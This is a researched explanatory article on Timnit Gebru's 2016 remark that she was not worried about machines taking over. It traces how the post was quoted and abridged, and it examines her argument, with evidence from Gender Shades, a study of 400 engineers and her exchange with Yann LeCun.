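# Timnit Gebru's 2016 remark "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world"

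## What did Gebru write in 2016, and what was she responding to?

Timnit Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist best known for her work on how AI systems treat different groups of people. In December 2016, she was finishing a doctorate at Stanford University and had just returned from Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading annual machine learning conference, held that year in Barcelona. She wrote a short Facebook post that began, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She wrote that she was worried instead about the AI community's insularity, arrogance and groupthink. Journalists still quote the post. Gebru later co-led a team on ethical AI at Google, left the company in a public dispute in December 2020, and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later.

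Gebru worked in neither AI ethics nor AI safety in 2016, but her opening contrast now reads like a statement about those two fields, which are often at odds. AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control. Much of the safety work starts from takeover risk, the possibility that AI systems escape human control and gain power over people. Proponents of this work often class takeover as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

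### A student who built AI

Gebru trained as an electrical engineer and designed audio circuitry at Apple before she turned to computer vision, the branch of AI that makes software interpret images. In 2013 she joined the Stanford lab of Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures had helped set off the boom in deep learning. Tom Simonite (2021) describes her main project there in a Wired feature, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. She and her collaborators had contractors and car experts label the make and model of 70,000 cars in Google Street View photographs. They trained a neural network on those labels and used it to identify 22 million cars across 200 American cities. Gebru then compared the cars with census and crime data. Neighbourhoods with more pickup trucks tended to have more white residents, those with more Buicks tended to have more Black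 residents, and those with more vans tended to have more crime.

The papers Gebru listed on her Stanford page for those years are about recognising cars and using them to estimate census data. A research workshop on fairness in machine learning had existed since 2014 and by 2016 could fill a hall at New York University's law school, but Simonite reports that she did not attend that year or the next. She told him that she "wasn't thinking about surveillance" during an earlier class exercise in detecting human figures in photos.

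### Montreal, COMPAS and Barcelona

NIPS, now known as NeurIPS, began in 1987 as a meeting on machine learning and computational neuroscience. Researchers present refereed papers there, and the programme also includes tutorials and smaller workshops. The 2015 conference in Montreal received 1,838 submissions and accepted 403, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. By then, companies also sponsored events and sought recruits there.

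At the Montreal conference, Gebru saw the worldwide research community for the first time and immediately noticed how male and how white it was. At a Google party during the conference, a group of strangers in Google Research T-shirts stopped her. One man grabbed her for a hug, and another kissed her on the cheek and took a photo. Simonite writes that the incident still weighed on her three years later, when Google was offering her a job.

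In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to offend again. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk, and that white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have been rated low risk. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis. The report led Gebru to question her own research, because the crime data she had matched against cars might reflect where police chose to look. Researchers call this kind of problem algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how fairly a system treats different groups. Around the same time Gebru began advising Joy Buolamwini, a master's student at MIT who had noticed that face detection software often failed on Black faces.

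NIPS 2016 was held in Barcelona from 5 to 10 December. Sebastian Ruder (2016) wrote in *Highlights of NIPS 2016* that attendance had grown by over 50% in a year, though official figures show a rise of about 36%. He classed about a quarter of the roughly 2,500 submissions as deep learning. Women made up 15% of attendees, up from 13.7%, a change that Jack Clark (2016) called barely perceptible in his weekly newsletter, *Import AI*.

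Gebru counted the Black people she met there, but published versions of her count disagree on whether the six includes her. Cade Metz (2021), in the New York Times article *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, gives six besides Gebru, all men she already knew. Simonite also gives six others. The website TOPBOTS, which interviewed her while she was a doctoral candidate, instead gives five men and Gebru. Black in AI, the organisation she went on to co-found, also includes her in the six.

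The accounts differ more widely on the size of the crowd. TOPBOTS and Simonite give 8,500 people, Metz more than 5,500 and Black in AI 5,500. The organisers recorded 5,231, according to a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025). An earlier fact sheet from NeurIPS (2020) gives the same number and labels it as covering the main conference, workshops and tutorials, so workshops do not explain the gap. Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017) reported over 8,000 registrations for 2017, up 2,000, which implies about 6,000 for Barcelona. The 8,500 figure probably began as hearsay at the event. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *We're in a diversity crisis* (2018), Gebru recalled that "someone was saying" there were an estimated 8,500 people.

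So 8,500 is almost certainly wrong, and it is unclear whether Gebru counted six or seven people. The correction makes little difference to her point, since seven people in 5,231 is about one in 750 and six in 8,500 is about one in 1,400. One attendee's count will also miss people, but even if Gebru had overlooked nine of every ten Black participants, they would still have made up only a little over 1% of attendees.

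She told MIT Technology Review that she had panicked. She saw the field growing very fast and reaching into every part of society, while companies talked about diversity without doing much about it.

### The post

According to Metz, Gebru wrote the post on her first night back in Menlo Park, California, sitting on the couch with her laptop. His article has the fullest version in print, which is four sentences long.

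Gebru wrote that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world." She did not say that a takeover was impossible or even improbable, and she gave no reason for her lack of worry.

Next she says she fears "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the A.I. community", made worse by "the current hype and demand for people in the field". She doesn't explain the connection, but presumably people in such demand have little reason to question their own field. Companies were making considerable efforts to attract researchers that month. Clark's newsletter of 12 December mentions that Apple's new head of machine learning presented the company's research at a closed meeting during NIPS, and that the Chinese company Tencent was planning an AI lab, hoping to recruit researchers of Chinese background.

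In the third sentence, Gebru explains why the character of a research community should matter to people outside it: "The people creating the technology are a big part of the system." "System" here has to mean more than software, and include the people who choose the problems, the data and the uses. She described the mechanism more plainly to MIT Technology Review fourteen months later: "When problems don't affect us, we don't think they're that important." On this view, a narrow group can do harm without ill will, by failing to notice what happens to people it never meets.

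Gebru ends by predicting that if many people are "actively excluded from its creation", the technology "will benefit a few while harming a great many". Her count of six or seven shows that few Black researchers were present, but not that anyone "actively" kept others out. Her evidence for exclusion came from experiences like the Google party. The prediction also depends on a link between who builds a system and whom it harms, which she asserts in these four sentences without evidence, as one might expect in a Facebook post.

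No public copy of the original or repost from 2016 seems to survive, so the text is known only through journalists. Simonite's version agrees with Metz's in substance but leaves out the clause about hype and the sentence about the people creating the technology. Metz's version may also be incomplete, since he breaks the quotation in the middle, and its punctuation follows the newspaper's house style. Gebru may clarify the original wording in *Deep Unlearning*, part memoir and part manifesto, which Simon & Schuster has scheduled for February 2027.

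### Why takeover was the obvious contrast

Gebru had drawn the same contrast before. TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn't Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022) quotes her unpublished article, in which she wrote that AI's future worried her a great deal. Her worry was about the "homogeneous, one-dimensional group of men" developing the technology, and she set aside the danger of "rogue machines". TIME dates the article to shortly after a 2015 conference, presumably the one in Montreal, but also presents it as a response to the ProPublica report, which did not appear until 2016. Either way, she seems to have had the idea before Barcelona, after which she added the tally and a sense of emergency.

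Readers would have recognised the fear she was setting aside. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more capable than people could escape their control and that the default outcome might be catastrophe. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, released an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, and many leading AI researchers signed it. Five days after the Montreal conference closed, the institute posted Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on its website. The essay opens with H. G. Wells's prediction of the atomic bomb.

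Newspaper coverage had moved the same way. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid crowd workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from thirty years of The New York Times. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. The trend rests on only 231 mentions of the fear in the whole period, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. But the worry was familiar, and some of the people discussing existential risk belonged to the community that Gebru was criticising. In January 2017, a month after the Barcelona conference, the Future of Life Institute gathered prominent AI researchers at Asilomar in California, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer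 Robots* (2018). They included Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI lab, whom NIPS (2016) had listed as an invited speaker in Barcelona.

Others had already written about fear of AI takeover and concern about bias together. In their introduction, Fast and Horvitz mentioned calls to regulate AI against existential threats alongside ProPublica's findings on race, without favoring either concern. Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI, argued in a June 2016 New York Times essay on AI's "white guy problem" that alarm about superintelligent machines was distracting people from discrimination by systems already in use. This was an early form of the distraction claim, which holds that talk of AI takeover or extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In her four sentences, Gebru says what she is worried about but does not accuse anyone of focusing on the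 wrong problem.

### From a mailing list to Black in AI

According to Metz, the AI community "buzzed" about the post. Before Barcelona, Gebru already kept what she called a tiny mailing list. She added any Black person she came across in the field, with a joking note introducing herself as "black person number two". Most of the people she counted in Barcelona were on the list. She told MIT Technology Review that the conference accelerated this effort.

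She made a plan with Rediet Abebe, then a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, and in 2017 they founded Black in AI, an organisation that supports Black researchers in the field. Others helped turn the email chain into the organisation, including the computer scientist Devin Guillory. The MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity* names him alongside Gebru and Abebe.

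The group held its first workshop at NIPS 2017 in Long Beach, California, and offered travel grants. According to a Microsoft event page, the aim was to increase the presence of Black people in AI "for both diversity and data bias prevention purposes", the same reasoning as in the Facebook post. Deborah Raji, a young coder at an AI start-up who was beginning to think the field was not for her, attended after Gebru waved to her across a crowded lobby and invited her. Raji changed her flight to stay an extra day. The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru* puts Black attendance at the conference that year at 500, compared with six in 2016. The figure of six was one person's count of people she met, so the comparison exaggerates the increase, but attendance almost certainly did rise.

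Gebru's research focus changed in the same year. In the summer of 2017 she joined a Microsoft group that studied fairness in AI, and while there she and Buolamwini completed Gender Shades, their study of commercial face analysis software. In the final chapter of her Stanford thesis she described algorithmic bias as a problem in most work based on data mining, "including my own works described in this thesis".

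## How has the sentence been quoted since, and what was left out?

Gebru moved to Google in September 2018 to co-lead a small ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had started it. Two years later, they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They warned that text collected from the web over-represents dominant viewpoints, and that the people harmed by the models' environmental effects are often not the ones who benefit from the models. The paper led to a break with Google, and journalists covering the break brought the Facebook post back to attention when they looked into Gebru's views from before she joined the company.

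### Fired or resigned

Simonite gives the most detailed account. In late November 2020, the Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name and those of several team members off it. The paper had already passed internal review. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send. According to Gebru's notes, the objections were that the paper handled topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture.

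Gebru wrote a six-page reply, then offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave after she had time to steady her team. The same day, she emailed a list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia replied the next night: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She also called parts of the group email unfit for a Google manager.

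Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that she resigned. Google bases this on her statement that she would leave if it refused her conditions. But she had proposed to leave later, and Google cut off her access at once and cited her conduct as a reason, so "fired" seems the better word. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, defended the company by saying that the paper was subpar and that its authors had not followed the approval process. When the host of the podcast Reimagining the Internet used the word "left" in 2023, Gebru replied that she always corrects people on this and that Google had "unequivocally fired" her.

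Two weeks after Gebru's break with Google, an interviewer for MIT Technology Review (2020) asked her to begin at "a much earlier point in this story". The following March, Metz opened his New York Times article with the Barcelona anecdote. He had adapted the article from his book *Genius Makers*, which he was already working on in 2018, so the anecdote might have reached print without the dispute. But Google had since dismissed Mitchell too, in February, and the anecdote now introduced a story about the company pushing out two of its own critics.

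### The printed versions

Simonite's profile followed in Wired in June 2021, with the post quoted in the main text and again in a pull quote. The Guardian published the third profile, *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’*, in 2023. Both later profiles left out the text that Metz had printed.

| Version | Mark between "not worried" and "worried" | Hype and demand for staff | Builders as part of the system | Exclusion, and who benefits |
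|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz, March 2021 | Full stop | Present | Present | Present |
| Simonite, June 2021, main text | Comma | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Simonite, June 2021, display quotation | Full stop | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The Guardian, May 2023 | Semicolon | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The punctuation matters least. With a full stop after it, the opening can read as setting one topic aside before the real subject. A comma or semicolon joins the two halves into one sentence, which reads more like a ranking of two dangers. Nobody can check which mark Gebru typed without the original.

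Omitting the words about hype and demand does more damage. In them, she tied her complaint to the hiring boom of 2016 and at least partly explained the arrogance. Without them, she seems to be judging the character of AI researchers in every period. Someone who read the shorter version in 2023 also couldn't tell that she was describing a much smaller field, years before ChatGPT.

Simonite's main text leaves out the sentence about the people creating the technology. It goes straight from groupthink to the warning about exclusion, so readers have to guess why one should lead to the other. But it keeps the warning and puts it right after the party in Montreal and the count in Barcelona, so anyone who reads the whole paragraph will understand that Gebru was writing about who gets to work in AI.

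The display quotation and The Guardian both omit everything about exclusion. The full post is about people being shut out of a profession and how that affects what the profession makes. When only the contrast is quoted, it sounds as if an expert has considered a machine takeover and thinks it is the wrong thing to worry about.

The Guardian's writer does explain that Gebru wrote the post in response to her count of Black attendees. But he gives the result as "only six people of colour" among 8,500 delegates, which cannot be right, because Gebru was counting Black people and Metz describes East Asian and Indian faces in the audience at the opening lecture. The 8,500 figure matches Simonite's, not Metz's, so the writer probably worked from Wired or from Gebru's own recollection.

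He also says that the post "now seems prescient", but the words he quotes contain no prediction. The prediction was in the sentence about exclusion, which he left out.

### May 2023

The Guardian published its profile on 22 May 2023. On 2 May, according to Rolling Stone India, Geoffrey Hinton had appeared on the front page of The New York Times under a headline about the risks of the AI he had helped to create. Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning and had been Gebru's colleague at Google. Other prominent men in the industry were also issuing warnings. A quotation beginning "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world" almost inevitably sounded like a reply to them, though Gebru had written it more than six years earlier.

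Later in the profile, Gebru replies to that kind of warning. She says that talk of AI wiping out humanity "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", and that it takes attention away from real harms. The second point is the distraction claim, which she was making in 2023 but did not make in the 2016 post. The post does share her later emphasis on the people who build AI, but The Guardian cut the sentence that expresses it.

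At least one reader then repeated the contrast with even less context. The reading notes that pelayoarbues published on The Guardian's article include the line as a separate highlight, between a passage on Gebru's car research and one on where language models get their text, but omit the count of Black attendees. One person's notes are weak evidence of how the line spread, and the longer text circulated too. The Living Library, a site that excerpts articles, reposted Metz's version uncut. Which post people know probably depends on which article they read.

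### Does Gebru repeat it?

There is no good evidence that Gebru regularly repeats the line in her talks for DAIR, though people often say she does. It does not appear verbatim in transcripts, slides or reports from seven of her talks and interviews between 2023 and 2026. She has spoken in public far more often than that, so she may have used it elsewhere.

The closest match is second-hand, from a January 2023 blog post in which Ben Crowell summarised an interview with her. In his paraphrase, Gebru is not worried about superintelligent machines taking over but about centralised power, crowd work (the piecemeal, badly paid labelling of data) and harmful uses of AI. If Crowell's paraphrase is accurate, she was still not worried about a machine takeover, but she now named these concerns instead of groupthink and arrogance. A research community might correct groupthink and arrogance by changing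 who belongs to it and how they behave, but centralised power and badly paid labelling would remain even with a more varied staff.

Her other appearances that year fit this. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) reports a February lecture to about 150 people on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Gebru told them that "trying to build AGI is an inherently unsafe practice" and asked for well-defined systems with a limited scope. She therefore seems to see some danger in the technology itself. In Ford Foundation's *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2023), she said she chose the word "distributed" for DAIR's name to counter the centralisation of power. She wanted researchers to be able to stay in their own communities and still influence how AI develops.

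At an event with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled her anger when OpenAI announced itself in 2015. She had written "a whole letter just to myself", objecting to "this Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people". Because the announcement came in December, in the week of the Montreal conference, the letter may be the unpublished article that TIME later quoted, in which she also complained of a homogeneous group. If so, the contrast began as a reaction to a particular company that promised to make advanced AI safe for humanity, and the Facebook post is a later, more general version.

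Gebru dealt with insularity most fully in *How to Avoid “Clique” Culture*, a set of slides from before DAIR. They are undated but mention Black in AI, so they are from 2017 or later. She points out that many collaborations begin over coffee, at lunch or at company parties, and that those meetings then affect whose research people cite, whom they invite to speak and whom they hire. She quotes someone at an unnamed institution who wanted interns only from schools such as Stanford, Berkeley and MIT. She writes of her first NIPS, in 2015, "I never wanted to go back." The slides give a better idea of what she could have meant by people being "actively excluded", since people can be shut out without anyone deliberately barring them if the useful conversations happen among friends.

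By 2025 Gebru was talking more about money than about how people in the field behave. She told Anika Collier Navaroli, the host of a Tech Policy Press podcast, that technology has no natural course of development and that what gets built depends on "who is getting the resources to execute on what imagination" (Navaroli, 2025, *Through to Thriving*). This is close to her 2016 sentence about the people creating the technology. She has kept developing that part of the post, which Wired and The Guardian left out, and does not seem to repeat the part they quoted.

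### "Will AI take over the world?"

She still discusses the idea of machines taking over, most directly in a lecture for JamCoders, a month-long residential coding camp for Jamaican high school students. The camp has trained nearly 200 students since 2022, according to UWI Mona's *JamCoders summer camp, a resounding success*. One of its coordinators is Jelani Nelson, a Berkeley computer scientist who also founded the Ethiopian coding programme where Gebru volunteered in 2016.

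The JamCoders slides from 2025 open with the question "Will AI take over the world?", followed by a game in which Gebru reads out statements and the students guess whether they date from the 1950s, the 1980s or the 2020s. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. A year later The New York Times expected the Perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1984 Business Week announced that AI had "finally come of age". In the last statement, from 2024, Yann LeCun said that AI would without question surpass human intelligence in every domain. Gebru concludes that people have been having the same conversation for almost a hundred years.

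The next example is her own Street View project. She shows the students how the press covered it ("AI predicts how you vote by looking at where you live") and asks whether they think machines might take over. Then she explains how the project was done. The system had to tell apart 2,657 classes of car. Some of the people who labelled the photographs worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and they left angry reviews when her team rejected their work. One complained that "apparently the virtually indistinguishable cars are super distinguishable to them". She then discusses data workers in Syria and Kenya and asks whether, knowing this, the students still think machines will take over.

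Finally, she asks who benefits from the story that AI will soon take over. On her next slide, she writes that worker exploitation and the massive theft of data and intellectual property "make AI look like it might take over". When she gave the lecture again in 2026, she added "environmental plunder" to that list, according to the later JamCoders slides. The 2016 line does not appear in the text of either set of slides.

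The lecture gives reasons not to worry, which Gebru had not done in 2016, but they don't address whether machines could take over. The four statements in the game are about how capable machines are or will become, not about AI escaping human control, and LeCun's sets no deadline that it could have missed. Early forecasters were too optimistic about timing, but the AI of 2026 can do a great deal that the AI of 1984 could not, so their premature claims are weak evidence about what comes next.

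The hidden labour is a better corrective, because a student who has seen the people who label the data is less likely to believe that a system taught itself, or to forget that companies decided to build it. But a system can depend on thousands of people during training and still be hard to control once it is running. If companies profit from talk of a takeover, that is a reason to check what they say carefully, but the claims could still be true.

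### The memoir

Gebru's book *Deep Unlearning* is the obvious place for her to tell the story of the post, but it was not yet out in early December 2026. Simon & Schuster lists the American edition for 16 February, and the bookseller Hatchards lists the British one for 2 March. Brittle Paper's *Ethiopian-Born Computer Scientist Timnit Gebru's Debut Book Deep Unlearning Is Now Available* (2026) reported that preorders opened in August, when Gebru said on Instagram that her editors had cut 50,000 words. An author note in Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* still gives the book's earlier title, *The View from Somewhere*.

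None of the publishers' descriptions of the book mentions the post. Verso, the British publisher, says the book follows her from her years as a refugee to the break with Google in 2020, so it should cover the Barcelona conference. The American subtitle is *The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, and the night she came home from Barcelona would fit that story, though it may have been cut.

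## Does it matter who builds AI, as the post argues?

The post contains an argument, though four sentences on Facebook left Gebru no room to set it out in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. The people who create a technology help to determine what it does and whom it serves.
2. The AI community actively excludes many people from creating AI.
3. A more varied group would make different technical choices, which would serve the excluded people better.
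4. So AI built without them will benefit a few people and harm a great many.

Gebru did not write the third line, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If a more varied group would have picked the same problems, collected the same data and released the same products, exclusion would still be unfair to the people kept out, but it would make no difference to anyone else.

Gebru supplied the missing premise in *Race and Gender*, an essay from about 2019, where she wrote that "who creates the technology determines whose values are embedded in it." One of her examples is a Palestinian whom the Israeli authorities arrested because Facebook's software had translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. She finds it hard to imagine such a mistake if Arabic speakers had dominated research on translation. That is plausible, since they would probably have put more work into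 Arabic, but it is a guess. She also points out that nobody checked the original post before the arrest. Different translation researchers could not have prevented that.

### Groupthink and the other complaints

The post accuses the AI community of groupthink, insularity, arrogance and exclusion, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Exclusion is about who gets into the field, and insularity is about whom its members listen to. Arrogance means overrating what they know, and groupthink is a fault in how a group reaches its opinions. The members of a laboratory can argue fiercely or agree about everything, whether it is all male or mixed. Gebru's count of Black attendees in Barcelona is evidence only about exclusion.

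The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the idea of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain how capable advisers had made disastrous decisions. His examples, according to The Psychologist, included America's lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Doubters keep quiet and the others take their silence for consent. He thought groupthink was more likely in an insular group, cut off from outside opinion and made up of people with similar backgrounds. Gebru probably had something close to this in mind.

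Later studies support only part of this. Simply Psychology describes an analysis of the Challenger space shuttle disaster that found several of Janis's symptoms but not the cohesiveness that was supposed to cause them. Sally Fuller and Ramon Aldag, who study how organisations make decisions, object that the model is too deterministic and that laboratory studies of it ignore the circumstances in which real groups work.

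Janis was also writing about small groups of advisers, whereas more than 5,000 people attended the Barcelona conference, many of them working for rival companies. Gebru was presumably using "groupthink" loosely. Showing groupthink in Janis's sense would require evidence that AI researchers suppressed their doubts for the sake of agreement.

Figures for 2025 or 2026 that separate AI researchers from other technology staff are hard to find, and companies have not always collected them. In 2020 VentureBeat reported that Facebook published some diversity statistics but did not measure diversity in its AI research lab. An older sample gives a rough idea of who works in the field. For an experiment reported in *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited about 400 machine learning engineers. Of these, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% were white, 15% were Indian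 and only about 5% were Black or Latino. The researchers thought this slightly more diverse than American software engineers as a whole. Women and Black people are scarce in such a group, but it is not homogeneous in every respect, and the percentages don't show whether its members challenge one another.

### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence for Gebru's argument is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing collections of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one and 86% of the other. A system could therefore score well on either collection while failing on most darker-skinned people.

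So they built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had relatively many women in parliament, and their populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each face's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers then split this scale into lighter and darker halves. They ran the test in April and May 2017.

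| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% wrong | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% wrong | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% wrong | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The systems' overall accuracy of about 88% to 94% hid the failures. The African portraits might simply have been worse photographs, so the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the parliament included both lighter and darker members. Microsoft's software misclassified only darker-skinned women there.

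The study shows that the products failed some people far more often than others, but not why. The companies did not disclose their training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru said that skin colour might not be the whole cause. Darker skin might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that the training pictures lacked. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) mentions a study that found skin type itself had very little effect. The result for Face++, a Chinese product, also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that white men build software that works for themselves. It did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, yet it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

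The study's origins support the missing premise better than its error rates do. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru writes that she and Buolamwini, Black women with different skin tones, chose to sort faces by skin type because they knew how unstable racial categories are. They combined it with gender because of their own experience and their reading on how the two interact. An earlier government test of gender classifiers had used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. But other researchers had noticed part of the problem by 2012, when a team reported that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults.

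Later audits mostly agreed with the study. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits, cites an audit of five commercial image-tagging systems, which also did worse on people with dark skin. Deborah Raji, the young coder Gebru had invited to the first Black in AI workshop, repeated the parliament test with Buolamwini in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from about 21 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 34 to 4 at Face++ and from 34 to 17 at IBM, although none of the companies had access to the test pictures.

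Amazon's system, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Metz reports that an Amazon executive replied that the tests were "inconsistent with how the service is designed to be used". But in June 2020 the company suspended police use of its face recognition for a year.

The repairs support Gebru's argument less than they might seem to. Buolamwini and Gebru, who was a Microsoft researcher by the time the study came out, asked a question that the makers of the three products had apparently not asked, or not acted on. But none of those companies can have changed its workforce much in little more than a year, so roughly the same people built the faulty products and fixed them once the numbers were public.

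### Raji at Clarifai

In 2017 Raji was an intern at Clarifai, a New York start-up that was building a filter to remove pornography from the pictures people post online. The company trained the filter on images from pornography sites and harmless photographs bought from stock agencies. A system trained this way learns whatever differences separate the two sets. The stock photographs showed mostly white people and the pornography did not, so the filter was learning to treat dark skin as a sign of pornography. Raji also found that more than 80% of the faces Clarifai used to train its recognition software were white.

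According to Metz, the problem was obvious to the intern but not to the rest of the start-up because the people choosing the data were mostly white men. This is his own explanation, and it is hard to test with a single case. But Gebru's argument depends on cases like this, in which a person from an excluded group notices a flaw that her colleagues built into a product without seeing it.

Raji told Clarifai about the flaw, but the company kept using the model, according to Innovators Under 35's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*. Her colleagues thought the flaw was too much trouble to fix. She recalls the attitude as "It's so hard to get any data", so how could anyone think about diversity as well? She then wrote to Buolamwini, and had more effect on the industry by testing other companies' products from outside than by raising a problem at her own.

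### An experiment on 400 engineers

Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They asked every engineer to write a program that predicts people's mathematical ability from the kind of information found in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the others were freelancers. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

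The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data that left out some kinds of people in a realistic way, described in a shorter summary of *Biased Programmers?* as a "dataset of convenience." The second received representative data. The third and fourth received the same flawed data as the first, along with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth also received a plain guide to correcting for the missing people.

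Flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of good data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias for those who understood it, though most people didn't follow it.

The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of unconscious bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. This counts against the missing premise, at least in its simplest form. However, at most about 20 of the engineers were Black or Latino, too few to say much about them. The finding is more informative about women, who made up 29% of the sample. All the engineers also had to accept the task and data they were given. Real developers can sometimes look for better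 data, as Raji wanted to, or argue that a product should not exist.

One result does favour mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, most clearly when grouped by gender. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore cancelled out some errors that remained when two men's were averaged. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, gets this wrong, as the article's own text shows. Individuals were about equally biased, but men's errors were more alike.

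Groupthink in Janis's sense doesn't easily explain the shared errors, because each engineer wrote a separate program and had no need to agree with anyone. People with similar backgrounds can evidently make the same mistakes independently, so Gebru could be wrong about groupthink and still be right that a narrow field has blind spots.

### The exchange with Yann LeCun

AI researchers also quarreled publicly over the relative importance of data and people in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred face into a sharp one. Given a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it produced a picture of a white man. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

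"You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias," Gebru replied, and told LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities. The Gradient reproduces much of what followed. LeCun answered with 17 tweets, saying he had meant only this case and had never claimed data was the only cause. He listed other sources of bias, including the goal a system is trained to pursue and the way people use it. He ended by asking for a discussion without emotion or assumptions of bad intent. Many researchers thought he was lecturing an expert on her own subject and policing her tone, while his defenders thought he was arguing politely and in good faith. Gebru left the conversation. A few days later LeCun wrote that he admired her work and hoped they could fight bias together.

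LeCun had good evidence about the data. The Duke team also blamed unbalanced training pictures. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after training on a more diverse set, the program's accuracy with respect to race was between 79% and 90%. But data was not the whole explanation, even in this case. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same underlying model with a different search method and got more non-white faces from the Obama picture, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Training on equal numbers of pictures doesn't guarantee equal results either. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites a Pew Research Center study in which every model recognised one gender better than the other, although each had trained on equal numbers of pictures of women and men.

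LeCun and Gebru were also answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why a program made a particular error, while Gebru was talking about harm, which an accurate program can also cause. In *Race and Gender* she objects to software that classifies people by gender, however well it works, because it can expose transgender people. Blaming the data also leaves open whether it matters who builds AI, because someone has to choose the data.

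The quarrel is mixed evidence about the AI community. Gebru's supporters saw in it the arrogance she had described in 2016. But prominent researchers, including Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, publicly agreed with her on the substance, which is not how a community prone to groupthink would behave.

### From who builds AI to who pays for it

Over time, Gebru has put less weight on representation. *Race and Gender* already asks whether researchers would work on drones that identify people if health agencies, not the military, funded most of AI. By January 2022, TIME described her main subject as power: who builds AI, who benefits and who decides its future. She had told European lawmakers that the best protection against unsafe AI was "curbing the power of the companies who develop it".

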